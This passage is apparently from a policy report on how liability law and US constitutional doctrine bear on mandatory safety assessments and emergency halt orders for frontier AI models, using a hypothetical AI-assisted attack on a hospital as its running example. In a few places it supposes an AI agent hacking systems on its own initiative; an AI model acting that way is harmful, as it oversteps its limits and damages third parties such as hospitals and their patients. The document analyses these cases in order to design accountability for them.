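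Assume there is an 80 per cent chance that the test would have found the ability. If it had, there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer would have fixed the model or withheld it. Without the model, there is an 80 per cent chance that the attack would have failed, since the criminals might have used another one. The chance that the test would have saved the hospital is therefore:

*0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448*

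A civil claimant normally has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. Each step meets that standard, but the probability that all of them hold is only about 45 per cent, so the hospital should lose. Juries rarely calculate like this, but a good defence lawyer would attack every step.

Congress could strengthen the middle link by prohibiting release after a failed test. If the developer would certainly have obeyed, the chance rises to 64 per cent and the hospital wins. If the law requires only the test, the developer can argue that it would have released the model anyway. Telling a jury this would be embarrassing, and it might support a claim for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

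Courts could also award damages in proportion to the chance lost. At 44.8 per cent, the hospital would receive about $17.9 million. Some US states do this for patients whose doctors diagnosed a disease too late, but courts have rarely extended the approach beyond medicine.

### Presuming fault or causation

Negligence per se helps a plaintiff prove breach but not causation. A statute could also presume that the skipped assessment would have prevented the harm, unless the developer proves otherwise.

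In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard could have said how they drowned. A developer that skips a required test likewise deprives its victims of evidence they need to prove what caused their harm.

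The hospital could still lose with the presumption in place. If the developer could prove the probabilities above, it would show a 55 per cent chance that the test would have made no difference. The presumption matters when nobody can establish the figures, which will usually be the case.

But a skipped AI test differs from an absent lifeguard because someone can run the test later. If the developer kept the exact version it released, a court could appoint an expert to run the tests that were available at the time. The results would help show whether the assessment would have found the danger. A liability law should therefore require developers to keep each released version for several years and apply the presumption against any developer that destroys one.

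The European Union has adopted a similar approach in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, or if the company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The court can also presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. Only individuals can use these rules, so the hospital group could not.

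In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan and co-authors propose that US courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, a change judges could make without Congress. When a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, the victim could reach a jury with less proof of what the developer did wrong. The article also proposes that courts compensate some economic and emotional injuries that negligence law now excludes. The malfunction doctrine would fit cases where an agent hacks a hospital on its own initiative better than cases where a model obeys a criminal's instructions.

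### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm from its model however careful it was. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A victim has to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that a test would have prevented it. In the hospital case, the hospital wins because there is an 80 per cent chance that the attack would have failed without the model.

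The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict control of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. The institute argues that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of grave harm and that only a few companies profit from creating that risk. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about design and safety choices stays inside the developers' labs. The point about evidence is strong, though a victim who gets past the first stage of a lawsuit can demand internal documents.

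Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, because they pay for any harm they fail to prevent. But it could discourage them from releasing useful models, since they don't capture all the benefits. A developer might withhold a model that would help thousands of security teams if it had to pay for everything one criminal gang did with it. Developers of open models would be especially exposed, because they can't cut off a user they learn is dangerous. Congress could limit strict liability to harm an AI agent causes on its own and require proof of fault when a person misuses a model.

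Under this rule, a developer would pay for damage even if it had passed every required test, so the only extra cost of skipping a test would be the penalty owed to the state. That penalty would still be worth having, because a developer may wrongly believe its model is harmless or expect that nobody will trace the damage back to it.

### California's SB 813 and protection for compliant developers

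Another approach is to protect developers from lawsuits if they complete an assessment. California considered this in SB 813. The March 2025 version of the bill would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body approved by the Attorney General had certified its model, unless the developer's misconduct was intentional. With that certificate, the developer in the hospital case would have won even if the hospital proved carelessness and causation.

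The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed a voluntary process that rewarded early action instead of relying on litigation. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis warned that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for. It also noted that the certifiers would audit their own independence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The state Chamber of Commerce and the association for plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill.

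By 1 May 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced the defence in his bill, SB 813, with a presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability, and developers do not have to hire an auditor.

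Lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* found the meaning of that phrase unclear but thought courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Judges could probably have considered a good audit without the new law. BSA, a software industry group, had objected that the bill could lead everyone to expect audits that were meant to be voluntary. That may well happen, since a victim's lawyer will ask why the developer didn't get an audit.

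The final version protects victims better than the original, but it gives developers little certainty. A reasonable compromise would protect a compliant developer from punitive damages while still making it compensate people it carelessly injured. The developer should lose this protection if it hid results from the assessor or changed the model significantly after the assessment.

### From the 2023 framework to the CLAIM Act

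Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework called for private rights of action, which would let people sue under the statute itself when AI systems breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. It did not specify whether skipping a required assessment would be enough to prove a company's fault.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given victims no such right, but the state Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, as well as penalties. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how rigorously the developer investigated its model's risks and whether it followed its own safety protocol. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to someone else.

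Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects as grounds for suing. For a design claim, the bill requires the victim to show that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, and a skipped test would be good evidence of that failure. According to the National Law Review, the Act would also cover harm before its enactment if the victim sued afterwards, which raises questions of fairness.

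In October 2026, senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. The main federal anti-hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

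The words "had reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its liability by not testing. A mandatory test would make the standard easier to apply, because a developer that skipped it could hardly claim it had no reason to know what the test would have revealed.

That month Representative Lori Trahan also released a draft called the CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

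| Proposal | Who could sue | What a skipped assessment would change |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Victims and the oversight body | Could cost the developer its licence; effect on damages unstated |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California's Attorney General | Would breach the bill and count against the developer on reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Victims, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general | Evidence of careless design |
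| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | US and state attorneys general can seek injunctions; developers also face civil and criminal liability | Harder to deny having reason to know about hacking ability |
| CLAIM Act draft (2026) | Third parties harmed by AI | Little, since even a careful developer would be liable |

None of the federal proposals is law. The White House also favours liability, but as an alternative to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws work better. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the same article that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, relying on existing law would leave some victims with nobody to sue.

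### What courts have decided about AI products

The leading US ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot, killed himself. The judge held that the app could be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and let most of the case continue. The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

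*Garcia* therefore establishes only that one court would hear such a claim. The case concerned a company's own user, not a stranger harmed by someone else's use of a model. In a newer case against xAI, a woman alleges that its chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, notes that she is suing the developer rather than the users who requested the images. A ruling on her claims could help clarify whether developers are liable when users misuse their models.

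Courts have been less willing to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that US courts will agree. But the airline was using the chatbot to serve its own customers, so the case doesn't settle how to divide liability between a developer and the business that runs its model.

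Developers are trying to settle by contract who pays for their AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for them. Such terms can't stop an injured person outside the contract from suing the developer, but they may determine who pays in the end. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would make contracts that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026).

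Product liability law could also make skipping a required assessment more legally serious. Courts often treat a product as defective if it violates a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. But the duty to assess a model falls on the developer, who could argue that the model itself complied with the law. A statute could prevent this argument by treating any model released without a required assessment as defective with respect to the dangers the assessment covers.

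### Losses too large to pay

Damages, like fines, are limited by what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would prevent twice that much expected harm.

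In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes using smaller accidents to make developers pay for catastrophic risks while they still have the money. When a model causes modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the larger loss that nobody could have collected. Suppose an agent does $5 million of damage, and the developer had also run a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $100 billion disaster, $80 billion of which would go unpaid. The punitive damages would be 1/1,000 of the unpaid amount, or $80 million.

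Weil's idea deals with the central weakness of liability, but courts would struggle to apply it. They would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and opposing experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 16 times. The proposal also depends on a small accident happening first, so it would not deter a developer that skips a test and whose first failure is a catastrophe.

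Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims and give insurers a reason to check whether the developer had done its assessments. An insurer could charge more, or refuse to cover a model, if one was missing. But a panel in Washington in October heard that AI risk is hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, Keith reports. Shared weaknesses are a particular problem because insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

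The panel also discussed copying the nuclear industry's liability system. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large US reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paid over several years. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total, which is about $16 billion with more than 90 reactors, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any damage above that. In a serious accident, operators also give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to prove fault.

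The worst US reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, so the larger pool has never had to pay. The pool may be more useful for its effect on behaviour, because each owner could have to pay for another's accident and so has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants.

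A pool of five frontier developers would need about $3.2 billion from each to match the nuclear total. They could probably afford that in normal times, but a disaster that frightened investors could damage all five at once, and a dangerous model might come from a company outside the pool. A cap on liability is also a subsidy, since the public bears the losses above it. If Congress offers developers a cap, it should at least remove it for any company that skipped a required assessment, so that breaking the rules doesn't earn the same protection as following them.

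### Shavell's criteria for liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with rules that apply before anyone is hurt. He used four criteria:

- who knows more about the risk
- whether the company can pay for the harm
- whether victims are likely to sue successfully
- how much each system costs to run

Developers know more than officials about their own models. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm can choose the cheapest precautions itself. But a developer that has not tested for a danger may know little more about it than the supervisor does. Developers' knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to let them choose safeguards than to let them decide whether to test.

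The case for regulation over liability is stronger for catastrophes, because a developer may be unable to pay the damages, as in the $100 billion example. This reason does not apply to a $40 million attack on a hospital, which a developer could pay for. Regulation also has an advantage where developers may escape a lawsuit. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the criminals used, and even when they do, causation is hard to prove.

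Relying on lawsuits instead of a supervisor saves little money for frontier AI. Lawsuits usually cost less because the legal system acts only after harm occurs, whereas a supervisor has to check careful companies too. But a frontier AI supervisor would have only a handful of large developers to watch, and one lawsuit over a frontier model could take years and need several expensive experts.

Together, the criteria favour using supervision to require tests and prevent catastrophes, and using liability for harms that a developer can pay for and a victim can trace. Shavell also thought that obeying a regulation should not automatically protect a company from lawsuits, because the company would then have no reason to take sensible precautions beyond the rules. This matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows which tests a supervisor should require.

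## Keeping the powers within US administrative and constitutional law

Courts can strike down any of the powers described so far, and frontier developers can afford to sue. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has limited what agencies can do under old statutes, how they impose fines and how independent their leaders can be. But the Court ruled for an agency on delegation in 2025 and on fines in 2026, so Congress can still create a strong supervisor if it drafts the statute carefully.

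States such as California and New York have more freedom than the federal government because the federal limits on delegation, independence from the President and fines without a jury don't bind them. They must still follow the federal limits on restricting speech, searching premises and taking property without a fair procedure.

### Whether Congress has authorised the power

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its duty to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to justify a plan that would have changed how the country generated electricity. The Court found that language too vague to authorize so large a change. Brookings' *The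 Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as a threat to anyone who wants AI rules.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the emergency tariffs President Trump had imposed under a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. According to the syllabus of *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Their view of the doctrine is not a binding holding, because Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

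The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now looks weaker. That may be true for trade, but the three dissenters in the tariff case, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, so a domestic agency that reads an old statute too broadly should still expect courts to apply the doctrine. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, more cautiously describes its future as far from settled.

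The doctrine is a bigger problem for existing regulators than for a new one. If the FTC used its power over "unfair" practices to require tests before every frontier release, a developer could argue that Congress never gave it that authority. The White House's 2026 policy framework rejects a new rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing regulators, but *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, argues that the doctrine limits how far those regulators can extend their statutes to AI. A new statute that names frontier models and expressly authorises licences or halt orders largely avoids the problem.

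The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 raised the harder question of whether the government can use export controls to switch off a model for American users. No court has decided this. Commerce had never used the power before, and in the tariff case Chief Justice Roberts counted a similar lack of precedent against the President. But the export statute expressly covers technology, whereas the statute in the tariff case did not mention tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh also noted in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security.

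Even when a statute clearly gives an agency authority, people can dispute what its words mean. Until 2024, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that doctrine, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Amon (2024) warned in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* that courts would have to analyse highly technical questions on which they may lack expertise.

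The definition of covered models is an obvious target for legal challenges to frontier AI regulation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine as obstacles to updating such a definition quickly. If a statute covered "highly capable" models and the supervisor later lowered its compute threshold to include a cheaper model, a judge could disagree that the model was highly capable.

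Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details, and the judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. A statute could therefore set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the supervisor move it between 10^25 and 10^27 after considering test results and improvements in algorithms. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* similarly recommends an AI agency with explicit but flexible authority, and also recommends that Congress restore part of *Chevron*. Congress could probably do this for an AI law because *Loper Bright* rested on a statute, but opponents would argue that the Constitution leaves interpretation to judges, and the Court has not settled that question.

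### Limits on what Congress can hand over

Congress can't solve these problems by giving the supervisor unlimited discretion, because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* pointed out in 2024 that even an express delegation has to respect this limit, known as the nondelegation doctrine.

The limit on how much power Congress can delegate is fairly loose. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund, paid for by telephone companies, that subsidises phone and internet service, even though Congress had not capped the amount the FCC could raise. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress need only make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation in only two cases, both in 1935.

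A duty to test models for named catastrophic dangers would very probably survive a nondelegation challenge. A power to "regulate AI in the public interest" might survive too, since the Court accepted similar words for broadcasting in 1943, but three justices dissented in 2025 because they wanted a stricter test. Naming the dangers, the factors the agency must consider and the maximum sanctions would protect the statute if the Court ever adopts that test. These details also supply the clear authority that the major questions doctrine requires, so a drafter can address both risks together.

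*Consumers' Research* also bears on the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, which are private bodies. The FCC relied on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needed, and the Court accepted this because the FCC kept the final decision. An IVO that only advises therefore raises little difficulty. But if Congress imposed fines on developers for ignoring an IVO's recommendations, a developer could object that a private body was making law. The Under Secretary should review a recommendation and adopt it as an official order before it becomes binding.

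### What is left of independence from the President

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It counted three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing rules that bind companies, deciding cases against them in-house, and suing them in federal court. A supervisor that held any of these powers over AI developers would probably have to answer to the President. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

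Some protection may survive:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court relied on the central bank's distinct historical tradition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Ballotpedia reports that the 5–4 ruling kept Governor Lisa Cook in her post during her lawsuit without deciding whether the President had cause to remove her. An AI supervisor has no comparable history.
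- **Bodies that only investigate and inform.** The majority in *Slaughter* cited an older distinction between suing people and gathering information to help Congress legislate. It did not decide how far this goes.
- **Lower-ranking officials.** The Court did not say whether the President can directly dismiss officers whom a department head appoints. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's broad language might even reach ordinary civil servants, though other precedents protect them.

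Congress could separate testing from enforcement. A body protected from dismissal by the President would test models and report to Congress, while an office under the President would write rules and bring cases. The President could still ignore a bad test result. A court might also see a power to force developers to hand over models as executive, so the testing body would be safest legally if it relied on models that developers volunteered or that the enforcement office obtained for it.

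Congress can also make an agency harder to misuse without restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a commission has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to extend a halt order. The President's party could not extend an order alone, but if the President dismissed both minority members, the remaining three could not extend one either. A voting rule like this helps restrain an overactive agency, but is harmful if the greater worry is an inactive one.

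If a drafter includes a removal clause anyway, the Court may strike it down and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it usually has, according to a footnote in *Slaughter*. The President would then control an agency whose powers Congress had granted only because it was independent. Justice Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. If the powers expired after, say, five years, Congress could end them by not renewing them.

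The FRONTIER Act has a separate appointments problem. Under the Constitution, a department head can appoint only "inferior" officers, whose work someone else supervises. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court approved the Health Secretary's appointment of a medical panel because he could dismiss its members and review their recommendations before they took effect. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary the final decision on halt orders but has the Under Secretary write the rules and license IVOs. Adding a sentence that lets the Secretary review the Under Secretary's rules and licensing decisions would remove most of the doubt.

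### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court relied mainly on the fact that these fines are meant to punish, and found further support in the similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud. Under *Jarkesy*, the Homeland Security Secretary's power to impose fines under the AI Kill Switch Act may be unconstitutional if those fines are binding without a trial.

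Phone companies then used *Jarkesy* against the FCC. In 2024 the agency had fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million over how they handled customers' location data. All four paid and appealed. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the rest.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, an FCC fine does not legally oblige a company to pay. If the company refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury considers the facts afresh. Unpaid fines accrue no interest, and the FCC can't hold them against the company in other matters unless a court has ordered payment. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have returned the carriers' money because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

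Congress could copy this system for AI, but it would have to keep fines separate from licences. If the supervisor could refuse to renew a developer's licence because of an unpaid fine, the developer would be under pressure to pay before any jury had heard the case. The supervisor could probably still consider the conduct behind the fine if it proved that conduct separately. A developer could also delay payment for years by waiting for the Justice Department to sue.

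The FRONTIER Act avoids the *Jarkesy* problem more simply by requiring the Attorney General to sue for penalties. But the Justice Department may decline a case the supervisor thinks is strong. Congress could let the supervisor use its own lawyers, who might be faster and more expert, but this would add little independence after *Slaughter* because the President controls both the supervisor and the Justice Department.

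Courts have not decided whether every AI fine needs a jury. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to impose workplace safety fines without one, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. A fine for filing an incident report late looks less like a traditional lawsuit than a fine for lying to customers does, but basing a whole penalty system on that difference would be risky. Halt orders and licence revocations are much less vulnerable to a *Jarkesy* challenge because they impose no fine.

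### Whether a model is speech

Courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders forbidding speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A release licence or halt order would face the same presumption if releasing a model counted as protected speech.

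The closest cases concern encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, held that the code was speech and that the licensing system was an invalid prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to court review. The decision is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

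*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code does when judging a restriction on it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the challenged export rules were valid.

This reasoning fits model weights poorly, because programmers can read source code to learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare article that developers have no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. On this view, selling access to a model is more like selling a product than publishing speech.

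Scholars disagree more about whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. In "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024), Peter Salib argues that the text does not express a message from the developer. In "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that most of it should be protected, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use tools for their own speech. Their argument is stronger for a model that hundreds of millions of people use to write and learn. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of the case, which later settled.

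The reason for an order may matter more than whether the model counts as speech. If Commerce halts a model because the model can hack hospitals, it is regulating what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The code was partly speech, but the ban targeted the program's function. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's sale or closure affected speech but upheld it on national security grounds. Courts would probably treat an order based on a model's ability to hack similarly.

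Ordering a halt to a model because it explains how to make a pathogen is closer to censorship, since the danger lies in the information. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act reduces the risk of censorship by excluding information that is already public in similar form. Congress should also limit such orders to models that give detailed help with mass-casualty weapons, and prefer an order to block those answers over one that shuts down the whole model.

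Procedural safeguards also help. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required the censor to prove its case, keep any temporary ban short and allow a prompt court decision. An order that expires in a few days unless a judge extends it would meet these conditions fairly easily.

The FRONTIER Act is weaker here because it bars most lawsuits against a provisional order. It exempts claims that the emergency-order section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but the exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order violates free speech. Judges read such bars narrowly when a constitutional right is at stake and would probably hear the claim anyway, but Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly permitting such claims. No appeals court has decided whether releasing weights is speech or whether halting a model is a prior restraint.

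### Getting information without violating the developer's rights

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts readily accept requirements to state plain facts, at least in advertising, but they are less willing to accept requirements to express opinions.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 concern duties somewhat like those in frontier AI laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The resulting reports went to the government on request, not to the public, but the court still treated them as compelled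 speech.

A developer might use *NetChoice* to challenge a required assessment of catastrophic risk, but its case would be weaker because testing whether a model can attack a network does not require the company to judge anyone's lawful speech. A question such as "Do the model's benefits outweigh its dangers?" is more vulnerable to challenge because it calls for an opinion. The law should require the developer to report which tests it ran, the results and which safeguards it used, and leave the overall judgement to the supervisor. How these cases apply to frontier safety frameworks is unsettled.

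Trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a pesticide maker's health and safety data could require compensation if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data. The company had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it.

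An AI statute should therefore specify from the start what officials may publish and what they must keep secret. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by exempting IVO assessments and their supporting material from public records requests. Letting the supervisor publish a plain summary of any serious danger would also be sensible, since a company has little protection under *Monsanto* against a disclosure rule it knew about in advance.

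Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment problem. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. This warrant is easier to get than a criminal one, because a neutral inspection schedule can justify it. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

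AI developers may be more dangerous than hotels, but they don't yet have a long history of close regulation, so Congress shouldn't assume that the exception allowing warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries covers them. It could let a judge approve inspections within a day, and give a company a quick chance to challenge a demand for records before facing a penalty. The law could still allow surprise visits with a warrant obtained in advance. Making inspection a condition of a licence would strengthen the government's position, though a court might ask whether the company had really consented.

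Using private assessors doesn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. An IVO with a legal right to see a developer's records at any time could similarly count as an arm of the government, although no court has ruled on an IVO's access to a frontier developer. The access rules should limit each search to records relevant to the assessment.

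### How quickly a developer must get a hearing

The Due Process Clause usually entitles a company to notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes its property, including a licence it already holds. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the company stands to lose, the chance that a hearing would prevent a mistake, and the government's need to act. In a real emergency the government can act first. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize food the city considered rotten and leave the owner to contest the seizure afterwards.

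But the later hearing must come soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled for the trainer because the state did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and decision after regulators suspended a bank official facing criminal charges, so the FRONTIER Act's 30 days would probably satisfy due process.

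The developer also needs to know the case against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company, which President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic, which said it got no written details in June 2026, might have had a good claim under *Ralls*, although the government could have argued that the emergency justified waiting. The FRONTIER Act's duty to share the evidence has no exception for classified material. It would be more practical to give the developer an unclassified summary and show the full evidence to a judge and security-cleared lawyers.

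A developer that disobeyed a provisional order would risk the bill's heaviest penalties, daily fines and prison for its managers, while the courts were mostly closed to it. This is a problem because the Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that a state can't make the penalties for testing a law so severe that nobody dares to go to court. Congress could let a judge hear an urgent challenge within a few days and excuse a developer from daily fines if it obeys the order while it sues.

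### Legal risks and drafting remedies

| Doctrine and main cases | What the courts held | Power at risk | Drafting that reduces the risk | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major questions: *West Virginia*; *Learning Resources* | An agency needs clear authority for a power of great significance; only three justices relied on this in the tariff case | Tests or halts based on older statutes | Name frontier models and each power in the statute | Whether export controls can shut off a model for Americans |
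| End of deference: *Loper Bright* | Judges decide what a statute means | Updating the definition of a frontier model | Expressly let the supervisor change the threshold within set limits | Whether Congress can restore deference for an AI law |
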